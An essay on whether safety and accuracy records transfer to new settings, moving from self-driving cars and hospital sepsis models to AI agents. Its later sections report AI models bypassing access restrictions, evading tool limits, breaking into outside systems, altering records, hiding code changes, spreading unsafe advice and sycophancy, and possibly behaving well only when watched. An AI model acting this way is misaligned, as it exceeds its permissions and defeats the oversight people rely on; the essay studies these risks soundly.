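These calculations all assume a constant chance of failure, which Bishop and colleagues say is certain only if neither the vehicle nor its use changes. They warn against using summer results to predict winter performance, and note that a single test car can't sample every region where a fleet will later drive. An assessor who has convincing evidence that a change has not made the system less safe can still count the old record, and will err only on the side of caution.

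The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too severe, since small changes seldom make a reliable system unreliable. They work out how much an assessor who is confident, but not certain, that the new situation is no worse than the old one can rely on the old record.

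In one of their examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in one city and wants to use it in another. It wants to be 95% confident that the car causes no more than one fatality per 100 million miles in the second city. Before any testing, it is 90% confident, for each city, that the car is a hundred times safer than this target. With no record from the first city, it would need 75.5 million fatality-free miles in the second.

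Suppose the company is also 95% confident that the car is at least as safe in the second city as in the first. By the paper's formulas, a record of 460 million fatality-free miles in the first city cuts the requirement in the second to about 17 million miles. But a record of 10 billion miles raises it to about 112 million, more than with no record. The company's stated beliefs don't rule out a car that is nearly perfect in the first city but not safe enough in the second, and an extremely long record in the first city makes such a car more credible. For the longer record to lower the requirement further, the company would need evidence that a car that does so well in the first city can't do badly in the second.

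## What happens when medical models move to new hospitals

A hospital buying a model that worked elsewhere is in much the same position as the company moving its self-driving car to a second city. Medical researchers call a test at another site an external validation, and they have published many such tests.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) distinguish internal from external validation. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population that supplied its training data, for example by holding some of them back. External validation uses new patients, usually from a later period or another place. Internal validation can detect overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, but not reliance on something peculiar to the hospital, because the held-back patients share it.

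One of their examples is a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays. On held-back patients its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with a fracture higher than one without, was 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when the patients were also alike in how the hospital had handled them, including the type of scanner and the urgency of the order. The model had apparently learned very little about fractures that it could use without such cues, and the ordinary internal test did not reveal this.

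AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Doctors often act on the predicted risk itself, so calibration matters too. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission after four weeks in a drug trial. Their data covered 1,513 patients from five international trials: one of adults in a first episode, two of adults with chronic illness, one of older adults and one of teenagers. All five trials used the same symptom scale and collected similar information at the start, which gave the models 217 variables.

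The researchers trained a penalised regression model on each trial and tested it in three ways. They then trained on four trials at a time and tested on the fifth. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of patients in remission and the share of patients not in remission that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Tested on | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Tests above chance |
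|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used for training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-back patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

The models' accuracy was 0.72 on the patients used to train them, 0.60 on held-back patients from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients outside it. The paper's abstract describes this as high accuracy within a trial and chance performance outside it, but 12 of the 18 points were lost within the trial, through overfitting. At most six points are due to the move, and perhaps fewer, because the researchers picked the best of 400 settings using the same held-back patients, which may have inflated the 0.60. The study is therefore a better warning about testing on training data than about distribution shift,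 since the models did not have a good record before the move.

More surprisingly, training a model on four trials worked no better than training it on one, even though pooling gives the model more patients and more variety and should make it less likely to rely on the quirks of any one trial. Chekroud and colleagues offer three explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials, although models didn't transfer consistently even between the most similar trials. The trials may not have recorded what matters, such as patients' social circumstances. Or outcomes may depend on how a trial recruits and treats its patients, which is the same for everyone in a trial, so a model trained on that trial alone can't learn its effect. A model trained on four trials has only four examples to learn from.

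Special training methods don't reliably solve the problem either. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared standard training on data pooled from several hospitals with seven methods designed for unfamiliar domains. On chest X-rays from four sites, none of the seven consistently beat standard training. On intensive-care records, some did slightly better, but only after the researchers had added a strong misleading cue to the data.

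### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that gives every patient in a hospital a sepsis score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction model gave an AUROC of at least 0.76, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found an AUROC of 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis.

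Some of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis isn't wrong but relies on billing codes, which he considers imprecise. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits. Its AUROC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. So a buyer comparing results from two hospitals needs to check first that both used the same definition of sepsis.

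Definitions probably don't explain all the variation, though. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external validations of the first version with AUROCs ranging from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients before using it. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked its performance over 227,091 visits at four health systems that had all tuned it. They counted a patient as flagged once the score passed a cut-off, which they set at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

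| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis (%) | 5.9 | 7.1 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| Median length of visit (days) | 0.9 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (%) | 13 | 26 | 25 | 20 |

The second version beat the first at all four sites and at every cut-off, so a hospital choosing between the two could safely have relied on the other hospitals' results. Predicting the AUROC at a new site was harder. Epic's own tests at three earlier sites had given AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues call their results consistent with this, but only Oregon falls inside the range. Even if all seven sites were exchangeable, each new one would have only an even chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three, so the mismatch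 isn't evidence that the new sites were unusual.

The cut-offs would have transferred worst of all. A cut-off of 37 caught 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needed a cut-off of 14 to catch the same share. Each site tuned the model separately, so the four results measure Epic's method combined with local tuning. Wong, Currey and colleagues say they can't tell how the model would perform without that tuning.

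### Predicting the next hospital from its patients

Results from earlier hospitals did give useful information about later ones in another way. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the first version across more than 800,000 visits to nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Someone who knew this could have guessed that the second version would do better at Emory and MetroHealth than at Michigan and Oregon.

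In the nine-hospital system that Dutta and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 2.9% of visits. That rate is between those at Emory and MetroHealth, which suggests an AUROC of about 0.91. The actual figure was 0.89 by the definition the other four systems used. An average of the four earlier AUROCs would have given 0.87, which is just as close, so we can't tell from this one system whether the sepsis rate improves the forecast. But the 95% prediction interval from those four AUROCs alone would run from 0.71 to the maximum of 1, which is too wide to be very useful.

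The pattern may reflect each hospital's mix of visits more than how well the model works there. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.92 for people whom the emergency department sent home, who made up about two thirds of visits, but 0.75 for those it admitted. The overall figure of 0.89 is high largely because it is easy to tell a very ill patient from someone with a minor complaint. A hospital with many short visits would therefore have a higher AUROC even if the model did equally well on each kind of patient everywhere. The typical visit lasted about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with most of a day or longer at the other two. This resembles the earlier wheat example, in which some fields were harder for any model. A hospital that mainly wants warnings about patients already on its wards should give little weight to MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92.

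### Model rankings at two new sites

A hospital choosing among several models needs to know whether their ranking elsewhere will hold there. Hanson and Jha (2026), in *Benchmarking the Domain Gap*, examined this for capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a small camera that photographs the gut. They fine-tuned 11 generally pretrained image networks on pictures from a Norwegian hospital, then tested them on pictures from a hospital in Delhi and from two German clinics, using the eight kinds of finding that all three collections label.

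The Norwegian ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the German ranking but only 0.19 with the Indian one. The two external rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with each other. Three of the networks show what this means for someone choosing a model:

| Network | Rank in Norway | Rank in Delhi | Rank in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B/384 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 7 | 1 | 9 |
| FocalNet-Base | 8 | 4 | 2 |

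Of the 11 models, the one that performed best in Delhi ranked ninth in Germany. Results from Norway held up well in Germany but not in Delhi, so a buyer who tested the models in Germany first would have been wrong to expect the same in Delhi.

These figures also allow a small test of whether networks that beat expectations at one new site tend to do so at another. Controlling for the Norwegian ranking, the partial correlation between the Indian and German rankings is

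(0.264 − 0.191 × 0.700) / √((1 − 0.191²)(1 − 0.700²)) = 0.19

which gives almost no support to the idea of a generally robust network. It gives little evidence against the idea either. With 11 networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7. The contrast between 0.70 and 0.19 is itself uncertain, since sampling error alone could produce a difference of that size. Even the two halves of the Norwegian data, each used once for training and once for testing, gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.57.

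Hanson and Jha repeated the comparison with 11 networks trained on a mixed collection that included some pictures from Delhi. The correlation between the rankings in Delhi and Germany was −0.21. These networks came from only two families and scored within about five points of each other in Germany, so there were smaller stable differences to detect. Hanson and Jha conclude that no single test site can stand in for the others. That is a sensible precaution, although the data can't yet show how unstable the rankings are. They don't establish why Germany's rankings agreed better with Norway's. Equipment may be one reason, because some of the German pictures came from the same model of capsule as the Norwegian ones.

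*Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger comparison, a 2019 competition to predict sepsis. The organisers gave teams training data from hospital systems A and B, then scored 88 teams on hidden data from patients at A, B and a third system, C. Algorithms that did well at A and B generally did relatively poorly at C. However, A and B had both supplied training data, so the results there did not test how the algorithms handled an unfamiliar site.

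The organisers scored each algorithm by AUROC and by a measure of clinical usefulness, which rewards early warnings and penalises late ones and false alarms. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 at A and 0.84 at B, but 0.05 at C. One likely reason is that the usefulness score depends on the cut-off for raising an alarm, while AUROC doesn't. Teams could set their cut-offs to suit A and B but not C, and the results for Epic's model suggest how much a suitable cut-off can vary between hospitals.

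### Why no model is simply "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that nobody should call a prediction model validated, however well it did at another hospital. They give three reasons.

Patients differ between hospitals, even when hospitals apply the same criteria. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Hospitals also differ in how varied their patients are, and any model is worse at telling patients apart when they are all similar. Across 104 models of heart disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 on the original data and 0.64 at external validation. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the validation figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from a more uniform group of patients and not from any fault in the models.

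Measurements also differ, because scanners vary and so do the people who interpret the results. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in the same 100 chest X-rays, they all agreed on only 52. A model trained on one expert's labels will seem to make errors when another expert checks its answers.

Finally, both patients and measurements change over time. EuroSCORE is a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. At the start of a ten-year period in Britain and Ireland, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, so it still separated higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but its average prediction had become nearly three times the actual death rate.

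Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, a model for predicting COVID-19 deaths had an average AUROC of 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval for a new group of 0.63 to 0.87. For the ratio of actual to predicted deaths, the interval was 0.23 to 1.89. A new hospital could therefore expect the model to rank its patients at least moderately well, but couldn't tell in advance whether its risk estimates would be far too high or far too low.

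Van Calster and colleagues add that even good, consistent results from tens of varied sites would not guarantee success at the next. The same is true of any prediction from experience, and a hospital doesn't need a guarantee. Their stronger point is that one external validation can't show how much results vary between sites, which is what a hospital needs to know. A journal that requires one such test for every new model may also encourage researchers to report whichever site gave a good result.

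### Updating and monitoring

A hospital doesn't have to use a model exactly as it arrives. Van Calster and colleagues recommend testing it on local patients first, watching its performance afterwards and updating it when necessary. If the model's ordering of patients is sound and only its risks are wrong, a very small update may be enough. It replaces each predicted risk p with a new risk p′, where

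logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The hospital estimates a and b from its own patients. Changing a raises or lowers every risk, and a value of b below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate.

For EuroSCORE at the end of the ten years, setting b = 1 and a = −1.05 would have roughly corrected the average predicted risk. A predicted risk of 20% would become 8%, and 5% would become 1.8%. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order of predicted risk, so the AUROC doesn't change. For the same reason, this kind of update couldn't have fixed the models of antipsychotic response, which barely distinguished patients who responded from those who didn't in other trials.

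Whether updating makes a model usable depends on which part of its performance failed to transfer. In some studies, the main failure is in the predicted average risk. *Validation of prediction models* found that among patients with heart failure, the effects of the risk factors hardly varied between hospitals or over time, while the underlying death rate varied substantially. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* left out one hospital at a time and found no detectable variation between hospitals in AUROC, which averaged 0.82. The error in predicted average risk did vary between hospitals, though mostly because of one hospital with few patients.

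Other models lose their ability to rank patients by risk, but it is hard to tell from small studies how often this happens. *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients* reports an AUROC of 0.769 on the 1,782 patients used for training and 0.753 when each of four hospitals was left out in turn. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy*, which studied dialysis patients at four centres, reports a drop in AUROC from 0.701 to 0.601, with individual centres ranging from 0.462 to 0.789. Each centre had at most 100 patients, so much of that range could be chance. A hospital with a record from only a few small centres can't tell whether its model will hold up like the first or get worse like the second.

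Testing a model locally also requires enough patients. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At MetroHealth's sepsis rate, that would take about 4,500 to 9,000 visits, or two to five weeks. The two small critical access hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. Small hospitals therefore depend most on records from elsewhere, although those records come mostly from large hospitals with different patients. Retraining the whole model requires even more data and can make it worse, as it did with BioCLIP 2 at the camera traps.

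Monitoring can catch changes that no earlier test covered. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts from Epic's model jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. A hospital could have noticed this within days without knowing which alerts were right. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the second version, but their study covered less than six months, whereas EuroSCORE went wrong over a decade.

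Once doctors act on a model's warnings, its accuracy becomes harder to measure. If a warning leads to treatment that prevents the illness, a correct prediction looks like a false alarm. The opposite can happen with sepsis, because the definition Wong, Currey and colleagues used counts only patients for whom doctors ordered both cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts those orders makes the patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis, and so makes the prediction more likely to look correct. They found no change in the sepsis rate after the second version arrived, which suggests the effect was small, although all four sites had already been using alerts from the first version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from doctors. A hospital can do the same for a trial period, but once it switches the alerts on, it has to judge the model partly by events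 the model has influenced.

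## Whether a record of safe behaviour carries over to new situations

A sepsis model can do harm only by giving a wrong score, but an AI agent working on a hospital's computers could also delete records, hide a mistake or ignore a limit on what it may do. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent more freedom will therefore look at its past behaviour as well as its accuracy, and hope that good behaviour in earlier settings will carry over to the next.

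A model's behaviour is harder to predict than its accuracy. Serious misbehaviour is rare, so most records contain few or no failures. A model may also detect when it is being tested and behave differently the rest of the time.

### Bad behaviour that spreads between topics

Training a model on a narrow task can change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and co-authors fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, and the models began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means acting against what a model's developers or users intend.

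Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether such behaviour spreads regularly enough to forecast. They used five openly available models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and trained each to show one of two behaviours. The first was unsafe advice, such as telling a novice skateboarder to start with big flights of stairs and skip the protective gear. The second was sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whatever they believe, for example that they can safely change their insulin dose without seeing a doctor. The experiment had five steps:

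1. Fine-tune a model on bad answers from one domain: medical advice or extreme sports for the unsafe behaviour, and legal or medical advice for sycophancy.
2. Repeat this with different training settings, especially the learning rate, so that some copies pick up the behaviour weakly and others strongly.
3. Ask every copy new questions from the trained domain and from others, such as cooking, home repairs or finance.
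4. Have another language model judge what share of the answers show the behaviour.
5. Plot the share in the new domain against the share in the trained one, on the same probit scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy.

In each of 14 pairs of a trained and an untrained domain, the results of all five models fell close to a single line, with an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, just as tuning did with image classifiers. So a developer who used these settings to stop unsafe advice from spreading to an untrained domain would mainly be teaching the model less of it in the trained one.

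Training only some of a model's layers had a different effect. Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers in some copies and only the last three in others. Where both kinds of copy gave unsafe answers to at least half of the questions in the trained domain, the share of unsafe answers in other domains was typically 28 percentage points lower for copies with the last three layers trained. Sycophancy spread almost completely whichever layers they trained. A forecaster therefore has to know how a model was trained before choosing which line to use for it.

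A line that fits five models closely may still forecast a sixth badly. So the researchers left out one model at a time, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the left-out model's behaviour in the new domain. They also left out whole model families, removing both Qwen models together. An R² of zero here means the forecasts were no better than using the left-out model's average.

| | Unsafe advice | Sycophancy |
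|---|---|---|
| Pairs of domains | 10 | 8 |
| Tests with one model left out | 50 | 40 |
| Median R² | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Tests with a negative R² | 7 | 0 |
| Typical error (percentage points) | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Median R² with a whole family left out | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Typical error with a whole family left out | 11.2 | 10.6 |

R² differs greatly between the two behaviours, but the typical error is almost the same. This is probably because sycophancy in the new domains ranged from almost none to almost total, which left more variation for a line to explain. An error of ten points is small enough to distinguish a model that has picked up the behaviour strongly from one that hardly has, but much too large to show whether a model gives dangerous advice once in a hundred answers or once in ten.

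Some models also did not fit the pattern. When models were trained on extreme sports and tested on medical advice, the line for OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the slopes for the other four were between 0.39 and 0.66. Someone who had tested only those four would have expected unsafe advice to spread much more in OLMo than it did.

The measured level of misbehaviour also depends on the judge. The researchers had a second judge apply stricter criteria to about 547,000 of the same answers. The first judge had called 25.4% of them unsafe, and the second called only 4.3% misaligned. Both sets of judgements produced a line, but a forecast made with one judge would be badly wrong by the other's standards. Hospitals that define sepsis differently have the same problem.

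### What a clean record adds

These results are the best evidence so far that conduct in one domain can predict conduct in another, but they come from favourable conditions. The researchers chose the new domains in advance and had results there from other models, which they needed to fit a line. They also deliberately trained models to behave badly. The frequency of the bad behaviour ranged from almost never to almost always, and a range that wide makes a high R² easier to get.

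A developer about to release a model normally has the opposite kind of record, with little or no misbehaviour in it. Suppose a model gives no unsafe answers to 256 medical questions. Its true rate of unsafe answers could still be 1%, or it could be 0.01%. Take an invented line with a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of −0.3:

true rate of 0.01%: 0.6 × (−3.72) − 0.3 = −2.53, or 0.6% in the new domain

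true rate of 1%: 0.6 × (−2.33) − 0.3 = −1.70, or 4.5% in the new domain

The same clean record is compatible with both forecasts, even with the line known exactly. In practice the line wouldn't be known exactly, because one fitted mostly to models that often misbehave may not hold for models that almost never do.

The variation in the experiment also came from how strongly each copy had learned the bad behaviour. Two commercial models trained to behave well differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't show that the one that behaves better on medical questions would also behave better on questions about home repairs.

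### From one agent to a team

A model's surroundings can change while its weights and its task stay the same. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that couldn't message each other. The researchers tested five Claude models and ran most set-ups about 30 times.

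One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a safety goal, to catch at least 95% of cases, and a business goal, to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the cases. Catching 27 cases, the minimum for the safety goal, would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

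Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The second job was to build a program that recommends news articles, with misinformation as the safety problem and page views as the business goal. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Someone who chose it for teamwork because its conduct barely changed on this job would have chosen the model whose conduct changed most on the sepsis job.

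Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, group members' tendency to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. On average, the single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the team. The gap was 18 points among runs that matched on whether anyone tested the program, 17 among those that also matched on whether anyone noticed the harm, and 4 among those that also matched on whether anyone tried to fix it.

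This is good evidence that the gap arises when agents notice a problem and do nothing about it, but weaker evidence about the cause. The last variable, whether the agent tried to fix a program that misses sepsis cases, was bound to explain a lot because trying to fix the program is very close to having one that misses fewer cases. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's final result, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news job, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

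Several obvious remedies were unreliable, including a group chat and having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. On the sepsis job, this raised the team's average score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's. No one had retrained the model, so the same weights produced a poor safety record under one division of labour and a good one under another.

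The gaps shouldn't be taken as typical. The researchers chose both jobs because earlier work had found a gap there, and few people would split such a small program among eight agents. The safety scores also measure which of two conflicting goals a team favoured when its instructions asked for both. On the news job, a team couldn't have met either goal even by ignoring the other. Half of the 90 test articles were misinformation, so any list of 50 had to include at least five misinformation articles, or 10%, while the limit was 5%. A third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, found a clear gap with Opus 4.1 but smaller ones with most of the other models.

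### Tests of a model and tests of a deployment

The difference between one agent and a team is an instance of a wider problem, which Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They write the behaviour B of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding around it (its instructions, memory, tools and user interface) and C is the context, including who uses the system and who supervises it. Standard tests hold S and C fixed, or ignore them, and compare values of M.

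Their example is a hospital that asks about an interaction between two drugs. One deployment passes the question straight to the model and returns its first answer. Another uses the same model but requires it to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. No test of the weights alone could distinguish the two deployments, because the weights are identical.

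The logic is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much the weights matter in practice. If M accounted for most of the variation in B, a test of the model would still predict deployed behaviour fairly well, and S and C would only add some noise. Even a large effect of S would be manageable if it were the same for every model, because a developer could measure once how much a given scaffold improves or worsens behaviour and apply that correction to the next model.

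The paper's own experiment suggests that corrections of this kind don't carry over from one model to another. It tested four scaffolds on three leading models, and people who didn't know which scaffold was in use scored 180 transcripts. A scaffold that told the model to help users check its answers raised one model's score for doing so to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's. The results on teams also support this, since moving from one agent to nine lowered Mythos Preview's score on the sepsis job by 59 points and Sonnet 4.6's by only one.

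Existing benchmarks also provide little of the missing evidence. Vishwarupe and colleagues examined 16 of them, and none scored whether an answer helps the user verify it. Of the 11 in the main part of their audit, only one gave even partial credit for letting the user control how the model reaches its answer. Good results on all 16 would therefore be no evidence that a model helps users verify its answers, which can matter a great deal in a hospital.

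### Failures that earlier tests missed

Real incidents show some of what tests leave out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description in the area.

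Anthropic says the cases of misbehaviour it has found had minimal effects. These cases alone don't show how often misbehaviour occurs, because that also depends on how many similar tasks went well. But they happened during the company's own testing and internal use, where its staff had the most control over the environment, so a customer with less control has reason to expect surprises too.

More serious incidents had come to light over the summer. In several cybersecurity exercises, Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it broke into outsiders' systems. In an assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic reports that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The audits had never included an exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs of simulation and signs of reality.

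A search through hundreds of millions of transcripts found no other cases as bad, but few of those transcripts can have involved the same unusual combination of conditions. The relevant sample size for predicting what happens when that combination recurs is the number of times it has already occurred, just as the agency had to count sites and not photographs.

Anthropic has since built simulated versions of these exercises. Its newer models misbehaved much less often in them, but still did so sometimes, and the company is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems. In the simulations, the newer models did serious harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings weren't real. In the original incidents, models had wrongly concluded that the real internet was simulated, or had assumed that a real company was part of the exercise. A model that can't reliably tell a test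 from reality may behave better or worse in a test than it would in the real world.

Improvement on a known test is also weaker evidence than the first result was. A developer who has worked to remove one failure can show that it is gone, but the same test provides little evidence about failures it was not designed to find. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on a set of scenarios in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but its Alignment Science Blog has also described agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

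### A shift that nobody can rehearse

Missed failures are useful if people survive them and learn from them. The hardest case is one where the first failure would do too much damage for people to learn from it.

In *Giving AIs Safe Motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones. Roughly, an AI that tries to cause a catastrophe has a real chance of succeeding on a dangerous input but not on a safe one. Developers can train and test on safe inputs as much as they like. They also need good behaviour on dangerous inputs, but they can't test for it there without taking the risk that the test was meant to rule out. Carlsmith describes the task as getting good behaviour to generalise from safe inputs to dangerous ones without room for mistakes.

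The methods that worked for other shifts have two problems here. Safe and dangerous situations are not exchangeable, because testers choose situations that are harmless. Fitting a line as Mukherjee et al. did requires results from other models in the new domain, and for dangerous inputs those results would be the events that people wanted to forecast.

The shift won't necessarily cause a failure. Models generalise well across many differences that don't affect how they make decisions, and the difference between safe and dangerous inputs might be one of them. An accountant who is honest with small sums is often honest with large ones. Carlsmith treats generalisation from safe to dangerous inputs as an open problem with several parts: getting AIs to follow instructions on safe inputs, making sure they aren't just pretending, learning how well sincere good behaviour generalises, and choosing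 instructions that would be safe to follow.

A track record is least useful for detecting pretence. Suppose one AI always behaves well and another behaves well only when misconduct would fail. Misconduct always fails on safe inputs, so the two AIs will have identical records however many safe inputs are tested. The second AI resembles a classifier that relies on a background cue that happens to have been right in every domain tested so far. The agency classifying animal photographs could at least look for a site where the cue reverses. Researchers can try the equivalent by staging a false opportunity for an AI to do harm, but this works only if the AI believes the opportunity is real.

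### The sharp left turn

Some researchers think that failure on this shift is likely. In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities quickly extend to many new domains but the properties that kept it aligned do not. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of advanced AI, reviews the debate that followed in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

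Pessimists argue that an AI working things out for itself gets feedback on its mistakes about facts and methods, but not on whether its aims match those its designers intended. A faulty proof fails and a faulty engine doesn't run, but a plan can work perfectly and still serve the wrong aim. An AI that keeps learning on its own could therefore become steadily more competent while its aims stayed slightly wrong or drifted.

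Pessimists often add an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection gave people a desire for sex because those who had it left more descendants. Once people had invented contraception, they could satisfy the desire without having children. Their abilities had carried over to the modern world, but the desire no longer reliably led to children. Byrnes accepts some of the lesson but thinks evolution is a poor analogy for how developers train an AI.

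An optimistic argument in the same debate reaches the opposite conclusion. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, so an AI might learn what people value well before it can do anything dramatic. Language models already seem to know a great deal about human values. The reply is that an AI can know what people want without acting on it. The agents that noticed harm to sepsis patients and did nothing about it are a small example, though they had also been told to care about costs.

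Byrnes attributes much of the disagreement to different pictures of future AI. Optimists tend to imagine systems like today's language models, which get most of their abilities from human writing and feedback, while pessimists tend to imagine systems that make discoveries and keep learning from them with little human involvement. If the pessimists' picture is right, a track record has another weakness, because an AI that has learned a great deal since its last test is in effect a different model, like a retrained classifier.

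### Many small steps

Optimists also dispute that AI systems must gain ability and freedom in one great leap. Developers could increase both a little at a time, watching for what goes wrong and correcting it before going further. Each step would then resemble the last, so the record from one would be reasonable evidence about the next. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI from human feedback, accepted in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people will have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but argued that they can still learn useful things from experiments and failures before it.

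The incidents of 2026 partly support this view. Models misbehaved while the damage was still limited, their developer found out, and later models did better in simulations of the same situations. Anthropic found no sign that the models in its cybersecurity incidents had aims beyond their assigned task or had tried to hide what they did, and failures of that sort tend to show up early.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the current ones have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed. It also bases this conclusion on how the models were trained and on direct assessments of them. One limitation it lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case the difference between one model and the next would not be small.

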